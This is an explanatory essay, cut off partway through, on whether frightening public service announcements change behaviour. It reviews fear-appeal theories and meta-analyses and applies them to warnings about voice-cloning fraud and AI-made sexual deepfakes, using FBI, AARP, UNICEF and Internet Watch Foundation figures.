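# Do frightening public service announcements change behaviour, and what does their record imply for warnings about AI misuse?

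## What fear-based announcements are, and which AI misuse they might address

A public service announcement (PSA) is a message from a government body or charity that aims to inform the public or change what people do, without selling anything. Broadcasters and publishers often carry PSAs free. For decades, PSAs have urged people to give up smoking, stay off drugs, use condoms and drive sober, and many have tried to frighten people into doing so. A message that describes a harm to frighten people into following a recommendation is called a fear appeal. Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, and their findings have a new use now that police forces, banks and charities warn the public about criminals who use artificial intelligence (AI) to steal money or make fake sexual images.

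One of the best-known fear appeals is the Grim Reaper advertisement, which ran on Australian television in 1987. A hooded skeleton bowls a huge ball at men, women and children standing in place of the pins, killing them. The narrator warns that AIDS could kill more Australians than the Second World War did, then tells viewers to keep to one safe partner or always use condoms.

The makers of such a film are trying to change several beliefs at once. Perceived threat is how serious a person thinks a harm is (severity) and how likely they think it is to happen to them (susceptibility). The deaths in the alley are meant to raise perceived severity. The choice of ordinary families as the pins is meant to raise perceived susceptibility, since many viewers in 1987 thought of AIDS as a disease of gay men and drug users. The line about condoms addresses response efficacy, the belief that the recommended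 action works. The film does little for self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the action, because a viewer who finds it awkward to raise the subject with a partner will find it just as awkward afterwards. Theories of fear differ over how these beliefs combine.

Frightening imagery means pictures, film or sound that show a harm in a way meant to arouse fear or disgust, such as a diseased lung or a crash victim. A fear appeal doesn't need such imagery (a line of text about early death may be enough), and many public warnings contain no imagery and don't try to frighten. The FBI, for instance, calls some of its written notices "public service announcements". A brochure from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) describes them as publications about specific scams, posted on the centre's website. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 37 for 2025, on subjects from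 mail theft to illegal gambling, including one whose title mentions deepfakes.

To measure the effect of fear, a study has to compare a frightening warning with a calm one that contains the same facts and advice. If a bank sends a plain notice to half its customers, and that half then loses less money to fraud than the other half, the bank has learned that warning people helps, but not whether frightening them would make a difference.

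### The ladder of outcomes

Researchers who say that a message "worked" may mean very different things. The table lists their measures roughly in order, from the easiest result to obtain to the hardest.

| Outcome | Advertisement against smoking | Warning about telephone fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A smoker watches to the end | A customer opens the notice and reads it |
| Recall | The smoker can describe it a week later | The customer can describe the scam a week later |
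| Attitude | The smoker thinks worse of smoking | The customer finds urgent requests for money suspicious |
| Intention | The smoker plans to quit | The customer plans to hang up and check |
| A single act | The smoker rings a helpline | The customer hangs up on a researcher's simulated scam call |
| Behaviour that lasts for months | The smoker is still not smoking half a year later | The customer still checks such calls half a year later |

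Success at one level does not show success at the next, if only because people drop out along the way. In an invented example, 1,000 smokers see an advertisement, 600 remember it, 300 say they intend to quit, 90 try, and 9 are not smoking six months later. A study that measured only intention would report a response from 30% of viewers, although fewer than 1% had quit at six months. If 7 of 1,000 similar smokers who never saw the advertisement had also quit by then, the advertisement led only about two people to quit.

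Recall can also mislead because smokers who are already thinking of quitting may pay more attention to advertisements about quitting. A survey can therefore find that people who remember the campaign quit more often, even if the campaign changed nobody's mind. Stated intentions can mislead because experimenters usually ask about them minutes after the message, while the feeling is fresh, and participants don't have to act on their answers. Decay and wear-out can later undo the result. Decay is the weakening of a message's effect as time passes since people last saw it, and wear-out is the weakening of its effect as people see it repeatedly.

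The measures can also move in opposite directions. A gruesome film may hold attention and be remembered, yet leave some viewers more likely to decide that the danger does not apply to them. Poor recall does not prove that an announcement failed, because a man may stop smoking because of an advertisement that only his wife saw.

The last row of the table is especially hard to reach with fraud warnings. A smoker can act on a warning every day, but someone who reads about fake calls in January may get one in September, with a few minutes to decide and a caller trying to keep them frightened. Researchers want to know whether people remember the warning at that moment, and a questionnaire given on the day of the warning is weak evidence of that.

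### How to read an effect size

Studies in this field use many different scales, so reviewers convert the results into a common unit, the effect size d. It is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average):

$$d = \frac{\text{average of the treated group} - \text{average of the control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

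If people rate their intention to quit on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, d = 0.3 means that those who saw the message scored 0.45 points higher on average than the control group. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 62% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The two groups still overlap heavily. If one person is picked at random from each, the one who saw the message has the higher score about 58% of the time. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

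The practical effect of a d of 0.3 depends on how common the behaviour already is. If people act once their motivation passes some threshold, and a message raises everyone's motivation by 0.3 standard deviations, the share who act would rise from 50% to about 62%, from 10% to about 16%, or from 2% to about 4%. Even the last increase could be worthwhile for a cheap message that reaches millions of people. But this calculation is valid only when researchers measured the behaviour itself, so a d of 0.3 on intention to quit cannot be converted into a number of people who quit.

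### Fraud with cloned voices and faked video

A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered video, image or audio that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. Voice cloning uses AI to generate speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Fraudsters use both to impersonate people their victims already trust.

Two cases come from *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026), published by AARP, the American membership organisation for people over 50. In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, a retired music teacher in Florida, answered a call from someone she took to be her daughter, sobbing that she had been in a car accident. A man who said he was a police officer then asked for $15,000 in cash as bail, which Brightwell gave to a courier. She believes the callers cloned her daughter's voice from a Facebook post, which is plausible, though nobody seems to have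 recovered the software or the recording. In the other case, David Amron, a surgeon who specialises in lipedema, a painful disorder of fat tissue, found a faked video of himself on Facebook selling a $50 "miracle" cream. Some of his patients had bought the cream.

Criminals can abuse live video in the same way. The FBI describes investment scams that put the faces and voices of celebrities or chief executives into advertisements and video calls. It also describes job applicants who use faked voices in video interviews to get into a company's network.

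The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893,346,472. These made up about 2% of the roughly one million complaints it received and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. Fraud against businesses through compromised or imitated email accounts came to $30 million, and romance scams to $19 million. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses.

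These figures are less reliable than they look. A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the total includes victims who wrongly suspected AI and omits those who never suspected it. The FBI thinks many victims never suspected it, and points out that all investment scams together cost more than $8 billion. That comparison is weak evidence, because the AI-related share would also be small if most investment scammers didn't use AI. The figures can't show a trend either, because KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted that no earlier annual report gave a figure for AI. The best available figure for change over time comes from Microsoft. According to AARP, Microsoft researchers reviewed 531,000 fraud reports to AARP and the Better Business Bureau, and found that scams which victims identified as AI-enabled rose 20-fold from 2023 to 2025. Some of that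 rise probably comes from victims having heard more about AI.

The most frightening kind of AI fraud accounts for a small share of recorded losses. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, the type that caught Brightwell. Even if all of those callers used a cloned voice, the sum would be under 1% of the AI-related total. Most of the money is lost to investment scams, though a sobbing daughter makes a better advertisement than a fake investment club. AARP's helpline shows a similar pattern for impostor scams of all kinds in 2025, with about 20,400 reports of people posing as businesses or government agencies and 700 of people posing as family.

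### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are fake nude or sexual images of real people, usually made without their consent. Some offenders use "nudification" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude one. The official figures here mostly concern children.

The widest estimate is in UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026), a statement about research that the UN children's agency carried out with INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network of groups that work against the sexual exploitation of children. It estimates that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, that was 1 child in 25. The researchers calculated the total by surveying about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country and scaling up the answers by population. One in 25 is therefore about 40 children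 in a national sample, and sampling error alone could move that by a dozen either way, though the problem would still be large. The estimate could also be too low because the survey relies on what children know and are willing to tell an interviewer.

UK figures instead count reports to Report Remove, a helpline through which under-18s can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken off the internet. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that the material in 268 of the 420 met the legal definition of child sexual abuse imagery. "Fake" covers older kinds of photo editing as well as AI. Children have only been able to tick a box for fake imagery since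 2025, so part of the increase may come from wider use of that option.

The foundation also searches for such material itself. It found 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in the whole of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). These are counts of images, so one child can appear in many of them, and a wholly synthetic image may show no identifiable child.

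### Who the warning is for

A warning about either kind of misuse can address possible victims, bystanders or possible offenders, and what counts as success is different for each.

Warnings about fraud are usually aimed at possible victims. Like smokers warned about lung cancer, they would suffer the harm themselves, and they can reduce the risk by breaking off the call and checking the story by another route. It isn't clear that they need more fear. Nearly nine in ten older adults in an AARP poll said they were worried about AI-enabled scams, while only 6% of people aged 50 and over in a University of Michigan poll felt very confident that they could spot false information made with AI. Children are worried too, up to two thirds of them in some of the countries that UNICEF surveyed, but it is harder to say what they should do. In July 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation and Britain's National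 Crime Agency warned parents that criminals can very easily turn everyday photographs into abuse imagery, and teenagers can't control every photograph that friends and schools have posted. Much of what they can do comes after an image has been made, by reporting it quickly.

Bystanders are people who can interrupt harm to someone else. When Brightwell's callers rang back for another $30,000, her 16-year-old grandson stepped in. He checked a locator app rather than trying to judge the voice, saw that his mother was at work in a hospital, and contacted a friend of hers, who advised Brightwell to stop talking to the callers. With sexual deepfakes, the bystander is often a classmate who receives the picture and can pass it on or report it.

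Potential offenders are a poor audience for public warnings about fraud. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour, and an advertisement on American television is unlikely to deter them. People who make sexual deepfakes are often easier to reach. South Korean police recorded 1,553 deepfake cases between November 2024 and October 2025, and nearly 62% of the suspects were teenagers, according to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025). Those cases made up 35.2% of the cybersex crimes police detected in a crackdown that year, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). The police figures may overstate the share of offenders who are teenagers, because teenagers may be easier to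 catch than adults.

Attitudes in Britain suggest an audience of some size there too. Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police. When asked whether it is legally and morally acceptable to make, watch, pass on or sell sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented, about a quarter either agreed or were neutral. The combined figure does not show how many gave each answer. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025) reports that almost one in six had made a deepfake of some kind or said they would. That number includes jokes and political satire, so it does not show how many people might offend.

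A message to this last group also differs in kind from a classic fear appeal. The smoker in an anti-smoking advertisement is the person who will fall ill. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate harms her, and the only risk to himself is being caught and punished.

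## How fear is supposed to change behaviour

Theories of fear appeals differ mainly over what happens as a message becomes more frightening. In the earliest, from the 1950s, fear is what makes people act. Three later theories give more weight to people's beliefs about the danger and the advice, though the last of them also brings fear back as a reason why messages fail.

### Fear as a drive

In 1953 the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley described fear as a drive, an unpleasant state that people try to end, much as they try to end hunger. *A new perspective on the relation between fear and persuasion* (Rosenthal, 1997) explains that a frightened person tries one response after another until the fear subsides, and learns whichever response brought relief. A fear appeal therefore has to frighten people enough to make them try responses, and its advice has to bring relief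 as soon as they imagine following it. A smoker who imagines a tumour and then imagines throwing away the cigarettes feels some relief, which reinforces the thought of quitting.

If the advice seems useless, irrelevant or too difficult, rehearsing it does little to reduce people's fear, so they try something else. They may stop paying attention, distort what the message means or turn against whoever made it. These reactions, which psychologists call defensive avoidance, also reduce fear, so according to the theory people should learn them as readily as they learn to follow good advice.

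The result is a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Mild messages give people no reason to act, and very frightening ones leave them with more fear than the advice can relieve, so persuasion peaks in between. Reviewers disagree about when the falling half of the curve entered the theory. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau, 1984) credits it to Janis's work in the late 1960s and describes a simpler drive account in which persuasion only rises with fear. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) traces it to the 1953 work as well.

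Janis argued in 1967 that the peak comes at a different level of fear for each topic, situation and type of person. That is plausible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. If a frightening film fails, a defender can say that it raised fear past the peak, and if it succeeds, the defender can say that it kept fear below the peak.

### Leventhal's parallel responses

Howard Leventhal (1970) proposed that a threatening message can set off two responses in parallel, and that fear does not have to come first and cause everything else. In danger control, people look for ways to reduce the threat, while in fear control they try to reduce their own distress, for instance by avoiding the subject.

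Leventhal used this distinction to explain results such as those of a 1966 smoking experiment, in which the most frightening film was the best at getting smokers to cut down but the worst at getting viewers to have a chest X-ray. Cutting down makes cancer less likely, whereas an X-ray can only reveal it, so a frightened viewer may see the X-ray as one more thing to fear. Timing may also have mattered. Rosenthal notes that the X-ray was available immediately after the film, when fear control should be strongest, while the smokers had months to cut down.

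Leventhal expected persuasion to increase with fear in most cases, because a more serious danger gives people more reason to deal with it. But he also thought strong fear control could get in the way, and he gave no rule for when it would. Other researchers even derived the upside-down U from his account. Boster and Mongeau conclude that the theory is untestable, since it fits every possible result but gives no way to tell when to expect each one. Leventhal's two terms, danger control and fear control, have lasted better than his predictions, and Witte later built a model around them.

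### Protection motivation theory

Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory of 1975 tried to specify more precisely which beliefs matter. It multiplied three of them: how bad the harm is, how likely it is, and how well the recommended action works. If any one is zero, the theory predicts no motivation to act. This is plausible, since nobody takes precautions against a harmless event or uses a remedy they think is worthless. But *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals* (Rogers, 1985) varied the three in descriptions of a hypothetical danger and found that adding them fitted students' intentions much better than multiplying them.

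By then Rogers had already revised the theory. The 1983 version, which Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* describes, added self-efficacy, the rewards of carrying on as before and the costs of taking precautions. It has two parts, called appraisals, which researchers can write as sums:

$$\text{threat appraisal} = \text{severity} + \text{susceptibility} - \text{rewards of the risky act}$$

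$$\text{coping appraisal} = \text{response efficacy} + \text{self-efficacy} - \text{cost of acting}$$

The rewards of smoking include pleasure and the company of other smokers, and the costs of quitting include withdrawal. A higher total in either appraisal means more protection motivation, which researchers usually measure as an intention to act.

Fear has only a small part in this theory. Haag, Siponen and Liu (2021), in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research*, explain that it affects behaviour only indirectly, through people's judgement of how severe the threat is. An upsetting film should therefore increase viewers' motivation to protect themselves only if it makes them think the harm is worse or more likely. A calm message could work as well as a frightening one if it changed the same beliefs.

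Rogers recognised that people who can't carry out the protective action may respond to a greater threat by feeling helpless and clinging to the risky behaviour, which researchers call a boomerang effect. His sums can't account for this, because a greater threat always increases the total. The theory needs a further rule for people who feel unable to cope, and Witte's model makes that rule central.

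### Witte's model, step by step

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, combined the two responses Leventhal described with the beliefs Rogers identified in the extended parallel process model. In this model, people first judge how serious the harm is and how likely it is to happen to them, a step called threat appraisal. If they think the harm is trivial or irrelevant to them, they never consider the advice.

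Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US authorities urged about 80 million households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because most underestimated the danger and thought their own homes had less radon than average. Making the test easier would not have helped much, since these people saw no reason to test.

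If the threat seems serious, people move to efficacy appraisal, in which they judge whether the recommended action works and whether they can do it. They then weigh that judgment against the size of the threat. When the message gives no advice, they rely on past experience and existing beliefs.

In Witte's terms, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines what kind of response they have. If perceived efficacy outweighs perceived threat, danger control dominates and people change their attitudes, intentions or behaviour, as when someone who thinks sunscreen works puts it on. If threat outweighs efficacy, fear control dominates and people avoid the subject, deny the danger or complain of manipulation. Someone who thinks it is too late to prevent skin cancer, for example, will try not to think about the disease.

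More fear can therefore help or harm, depending on people's efficacy. For people with high efficacy, persuasion keeps rising as the threat grows, because the threat never overtakes their confidence. For people with very low efficacy, a serious threat leads straight to fear control. For people in between, persuasion rises until the threat overtakes efficacy, and then falls. This pattern resembles the drive theory's upside-down U, but Witte's model ties the peak to the balance between threat and efficacy, which researchers can at least try to measure.

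### The cloned grandchild

Suppose a charity makes a film about a 74-year-old woman who answers the phone and hears what sounds like her grandson, sobbing that he has been arrested. She hands her savings to a courier. An hour later, her real grandson rings to ask about Sunday lunch. One version of the film ends there, while the other also advises viewers to hang up on such a call and ring the relative back on a number they already have.

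According to the drive theory, the version without advice frightens viewers but gives them no action to rehearse that would relieve the fear. They have to find relief themselves, and they may be tempted to think "I'd know my own grandson's voice", a belief that a fraudster with a voice-cloning tool relies on. The version with advice lets viewers picture themselves ending the call and reaching the real grandson, and the relief this brings should help them learn what to do. But if the film goes on to show the woman losing her house, the advice may no longer calm them, and the film should be less persuasive.

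Leventhal's account gives a looser prediction. Without advice, some viewers will practise danger control by asking a relative or their bank what to do, and others will practise fear control by changing the channel. The advice in the second film should help danger control by giving viewers a solution, so that film should usually persuade more people. The theory doesn't predict how many viewers would still turn away.

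The table uses invented ratings from one viewer to make the other two theories easier to compare. When the film gives no advice, the last three rows refer to the viewer's own plan of listening for flaws in the voice.

| Belief, rated from 1 to 7 | Film without advice | Film with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 6 | 6 |
| Susceptibility | 5 | 5 |
| Reward of paying at once (the relief of having helped) | 3 | 3 |
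| Response efficacy | 2 | 6 |
| Self-efficacy | 2 | 6 |
| Cost of acting | 2 | 3 |

The response cost is higher with the advice because hanging up on a crying grandchild is painful if the call might be real. In protection motivation theory, the threat appraisal is 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 for both films. The coping appraisal is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 without advice and 6 + 6 − 3 = 9 with it. Under the simplifying assumption that the two appraisals count equally, the totals are 10 without advice and 17 with it. Both films should therefore motivate the viewer, the one with advice more strongly. But if the boomerang effect occurs, the film without advice could leave a helpless viewer worse off than no film.

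Witte's model gives a sharper contrast between the films. Perceived threat is 6 + 5 = 11 for both. Without advice, perceived efficacy is 2 + 2 = 4, which is 7 points below threat, so the viewer goes into fear control. With advice, efficacy is 12, one point above threat, so the viewer goes into danger control. A harsher ending that raised severity and susceptibility to 7 each would increase threat to 14 and put the viewer in fear control even with the same advice. But a viewer whose family has already agreed to check such calls might respond well to either version, and one with no grandchildren might ignore both.

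A trial of these two films would measure the effect of the advice, since the frightening part is identical. To measure the effect of fear, the charity would also need to test a calm notice with the same content. The simple drive theory predicts that the notice would do little, because it creates no drive. Rogers's and Witte's theories predict that it could work if it convinces readers that the scam is serious and could happen to them.

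### Where the tipping point lies

The subtraction in the example uses raw ratings, as Witte does in an illustration about AIDS. There, threat ratings adding up to 22 and efficacy ratings adding up to 7 give −15, which predicts fear control. Raising efficacy to 23 gives +1, which predicts danger control. But a 6 for severity and a 6 for self-efficacy don't measure the same thing, and nothing guarantees that one cancels out the other. Witte's actual formula therefore puts both on a common scale:

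$$\text{discriminating value} = z_{\text{efficacy}} - z_{\text{threat}}$$

Here z is how many standard deviations a person's score is above or below the average in the study. A positive value predicts danger control, and a negative value predicts fear control.

This solves the problem of units, but because the formula compares each person with the rest of the sample, it will tend to put about half of any sample on each side of zero. A group of confident people would divide in much the same way as a group of helpless ones. In Witte's two pilot studies, the formula put 20 students in danger control and 19 in fear control in the first, and 78 and 67 in the second. The formula may show which people in a group are closer to fear control, but it can't show whether the group as a whole has passed the tipping point, which a campaign planner needs to know. Witte called the results preliminary and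 expected the tipping point to vary with the topic, the population and the individual.

*Risk perception and behavior in Egyptian adolescent pesticide applicators* uses a different cutoff, counting a teenager's perceived threat or efficacy as high if their answers averaged at least "agree" on a five-point scale. This cutoff doesn't depend on the rest of the sample, but the choice of "agree" is a convention. *Testing the Dominant Mediator in EPPM* (Xie, Siponen and colleagues, 2024) objects to sorting people into two groups at all, and instead compares how strongly fear and efficacy each influence behaviour across the whole sample. It also discusses a newer version of the formula that compares efficacy with fear rather than with perceived threat. So researchers haven't settled what efficacy is supposed to outweigh, or by how much.

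These beliefs are also hard to measure before a campaign. Nearly all of Witte's students rated AIDS as extremely serious, so the answers didn't distinguish one student from another. Witte instead asked them to rank it among other terrible ways to die, such as drowning or being buried alive. Nearly everyone would probably rate losing their life savings as extremely serious too. Avoidance is even harder to detect, because people who push a thought away may not know they are doing it. An audience in fear control can also look the same as one that never noticed the message, since neither acts on it.

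Witte advises campaigns to concentrate on efficacy if the audience is already in fear control, and to discuss both threat and efficacy if it is in danger control. In American polls on AI scams, most older adults were worried and few people over 50 felt very confident of spotting AI-made falsehoods. These results seem to support the first approach, but they aren't conclusive because the polls didn't measure confidence in other responses. Someone who can't recognise a fake voice may still be confident about hanging up and dialling a number.

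### Reactance, wear-out and decay

A message can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the balance between threat and efficacy. One is reactance, which is resistance to a message that people feel threatens their freedom to choose. Witte treats reactance as a form of fear control, but people can resent an instruction without being afraid. A retired accountant may know that calling back works and be able to do it, yet still dislike a film that portrays older people as easy to fool. Clearer instructions won't remove that objection, though a more respectful film might.

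Reactance doesn't always mean that a message has failed. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) cites a four-country study in which smokers who reacted more strongly against cigarette warnings were slightly more likely to try to quit. Perhaps these smokers were the ones who had noticed the warnings and felt that they applied to them. The study found an association, so it doesn't show that provoking reactance leads smokers to try to quit.

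Repetition causes wear-out. By the tenth viewing, people know that the voice is fake, feel less shock and learn nothing new from the film. According to the drive theory, a film that no longer frightens people no longer motivates them. In Rogers's theory, the loss of fear matters less, as long as viewers still believe what they learned the first time. Repeated fraud warnings may also lower perceived susceptibility, because someone who has seen dozens of them and never had a suspicious call could reasonably conclude that they are not a likely target.

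Decay happens as time passes without people seeing the message. Fear usually fades sooner than knowledge, but Haag and colleagues point out that in Rogers's theory people may take precautions even after the fear has gone. A viewer who was too upset to think about the film on the night might even consider its advice more calmly the following week. But the advice can fade too, and the obvious remedy, showing the film again, hastens wear-out.

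Decay is a particular problem for warnings about the cloned-grandchild scam because the fraudster also uses something very like a fear appeal. The sobbing voice makes the harm seem severe and immediate, and the supposed police officer offers a response that looks easy and effective: giving cash to a courier. In Witte's terms, the call puts the victim into danger control over a danger that doesn't exist. To interrupt this, the victim has to remember the film's advice, and none of the four theories can be used to calculate how long that memory will last.

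## Laboratory experiments and what their combined results show

Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published the first well-known experiment on fear appeals in 1953. They randomly divided the freshman class of a Connecticut high school into four groups of 50. Three groups heard different versions of a 15-minute illustrated talk on dental hygiene, all with the same advice about brushing. In the most frightening version, the speaker showed photographs of diseased mouths and warned that neglected teeth could lead to paralysis, kidney damage or blindness. A moderate version described the dangers more matter-of-factly, and a mild one hardly mentioned them. The fourth group heard a talk about the human eye.

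Of the three talks about teeth, the most frightening one worried students the most but changed their habits the least. A week later, Janis and Feshbach counted the students in each group whose habits had moved closer to the advice and subtracted those whose habits had moved away from it. The net gain was 18 of 50 students (36%) for the mild talk, 11 (22%) for the moderate one and 4 (8%) for the frightening one. The group that heard a talk about the eye showed no net change. The result helped to give scare tactics a bad name, but it is weaker evidence against them than its reputation suggests. The students reported their own brushing, and some may not have believed that bad teeth could blind them. The frightening talk also did slightly better than the one about the eye, so it did not backfire.

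Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones (1965) tested practical help as well as fear. They gave Yale seniors a frightening or milder booklet about tetanus and told them that the university health service offered free injections. Some students also received a plan, with a campus map showing the health service and a request to find a good time to go in their weekly timetable. The frightening booklet made students more favourable to vaccination and more likely to say they would get it, but it made no clear difference to whether they went. But about 28% of the students who received the plan had the injection, compared with 3% of those who did not receive it.

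Final-year students presumably knew where the health service was, so the plan probably worked by getting them to choose a time. Each side had only roughly 30 students, so the percentages come to about eight people against one. Another group received the plan without either booklet, and none of them went. People may therefore need some reason to act before a plan helps them, although in this experiment a mild reason worked about as well as a frightening one.

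### The average effect

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, by Tannenbaum and colleagues, covers 127 articles, 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every experiment compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one, a neutral one or no message. The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.22 to 0.35.

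When Tannenbaum and colleagues separated the outcomes, the average effects were 0.23 for attitudes, 0.31 for intentions and 0.27 for behaviour. Behaviour changed almost as much as intention, which is surprising because people often fail to do what they intend. But the figures come largely from different experiments, since 170 of the 248 samples supplied only one kind of outcome. The estimate for behaviour is also less precise (0.13 to 0.42), and the measures behind it range from medical records to people's own reports of whether they had sought help.

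Results varied widely around the average, and chance would explain only about 15% of the variation between samples. Most samples consisted of university students and averaged 0.34, while the 45 samples from the general population averaged 0.14. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap could be due to chance, but the lower figure may be the better guide to the effect of an announcement on national television. By topic, the averages ranged from 0.49 for alcohol and drugs to 0.06 for dental hygiene, where the data are compatible with no effect.

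Meta-analyses can also overstate an effect if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested for this in several ways and found no sign of it, but the tests were indirect and 91% of the articles in their analysis were published.

### Do fear appeals double the chance of change?

Press coverage of the 2015 meta-analysis carried the claim that fear appeals "more than double" the probability of change. One way to check it is to convert d into an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Tannenbaum and colleagues turned odds ratios into d by taking the natural logarithm and dividing by 1.81. Reversing that step gives:

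$$\text{odds ratio} = e^{1.81 \times 0.29} \approx 1.7$$

The confidence interval for d corresponds to odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.9. How much an odds ratio of 1.7 increases the probability of acting depends on how many people would have acted anyway, so it does not mean a 1.7-fold increase. The table shows the conversion for three starting probabilities. Its last column uses d = 0.43, the average for messages with a statement about response efficacy, self-efficacy or both.

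| Share who would act anyway | With an average fear appeal (d = 0.29) | With a fear appeal that includes an efficacy statement (d = 0.43) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 62.8% | 68.5% |

The average fear appeal does not double the probability in any row, and messages with an efficacy statement do so only for the rarest act. Assuming a motivation threshold instead favours the claim more, raising 2% to nearly 4%. Doubling is therefore conceivable for something hardly anyone already does, but the claim is wrong as a general statement. It also relies on reading a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour as a count of people who changed.

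### How much of the effect comes from fear

The average of 0.29 does not measure the effect of fear alone. When an experiment had more than one possible comparison group, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred one that had seen no message, then one that had seen a neutral message, and last one that had seen a less frightening message. Where the comparison group saw no message, a calm message might have achieved much of the same effect.

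Experiments with at least three levels of fear are a better test of fear itself. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 such samples and compared the most frightening message with the middle one. The average difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They suggest that fear has a maximum useful level, beyond which more of it neither helps nor harms. This is reasonable, but the interval is also consistent with a modest effect in either direction. One sample of 59 people had an extreme result of −2.58, and the unweighted average is about −0.06 with that sample and +0.06 without it.

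These experiments do not support the upside-down U that drive theory predicts, at least when researchers compare different people. The curve may still describe what happens within one person. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, cite two studies that followed how fear and persuasion varied within individuals and found a curve. They could not include these within-person changes in their own meta-analysis because too few experiments have measured them.

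The contrast between frightening people and persuading them is sharpest in experiments on driving. In *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013) combined 13 experiments from 1990 to 2011 with 3,044 participants. The messages had a very large effect on fear, with a correlation of r = 0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1 (d of about 1.7). Their effect on driving was not statistically significant, at r = 0.03 (d of about 0.06). Even the top of the confidence interval corresponds to a d of 0.14, half the overall average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found. In the experiments that used video, the effect on fear was just as strong and the effect on driving was practically zero.

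These experiments have two limitations as evidence about road safety. First, nobody drove on a real road. Most participants said how they intended to drive, and the rest used a simulator or chose a speed while watching filmed traffic. Second, only four of the 13 experiments measured fear, and only two of those also measured driving intentions. The contrast between the effects on fear and on driving therefore comes mostly from different groups of people, and it does not show that the same drivers were frightened but did not change their driving or their intentions. Still, the result fits the larger meta-analysis, where the average effect on driving safety was 0.11 and the interval included zero.

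Frightening messages may make some drivers more willing to take risks. Carey and colleagues note five experiments in which a reminder of death was followed by riskier intentions among people whose self-esteem depended on their driving. A young man proud of how fast he can take a bend may see a film about a fatal crash as a challenge to his skill. Such men are among the drivers that road-safety campaigns most want to reach, so an average across all viewers could hide a failure with the main audience.

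Pictures and film do not seem to have an advantage over words either. In the larger meta-analysis, the average effect was d = 0.36 for text messages and 0.20 for messages with pictures or video. The intervals overlap and the experiments differed in many other ways, so this does not prove that text is better. But the laboratory evidence gives campaigners no particular reason to expect a gruesome film to work better than a clear paragraph.

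Calm messages have sometimes done better than frightening ones. Bigsby and Albarracín describe a 2008 experiment by Robin Nabi and colleagues in which every message contained advice. Among men who felt they already knew a lot about the subject, advice alone was more persuasive than advice with a strong or weak fear appeal. Women who felt well informed responded about equally to the frightening and calm messages. If well-informed people already accept that a danger is serious, describing it again may add little.

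### Telling people what works

A frightening message usually works better when it also assures people that the recommended action is effective (response efficacy) or that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, messages with an efficacy statement averaged d = 0.43, and messages without one averaged 0.21. An earlier meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) also found that strong fear appeals produced the most behaviour change when combined with high-efficacy messages, and the most defensive reactions when combined with low-efficacy messages. But a message in Witte and Allen's main analysis could count as high in efficacy if it addressed either kind, so the analysis could not show which of the two mattered.

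Bigsby and Albarracín tried to separate the effect of telling people that an action works from the effect of addressing self-efficacy, their belief that they can carry it out. They used 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. The overall effect was d = 0.31. Fear appeals that said the action works averaged 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that said nothing about it. Messages that taught people how to carry out the action counted as addressing self-efficacy. There was no such gap for self-efficacy, as the average was 0.29 when the message addressed it and 0.31 when it did not.

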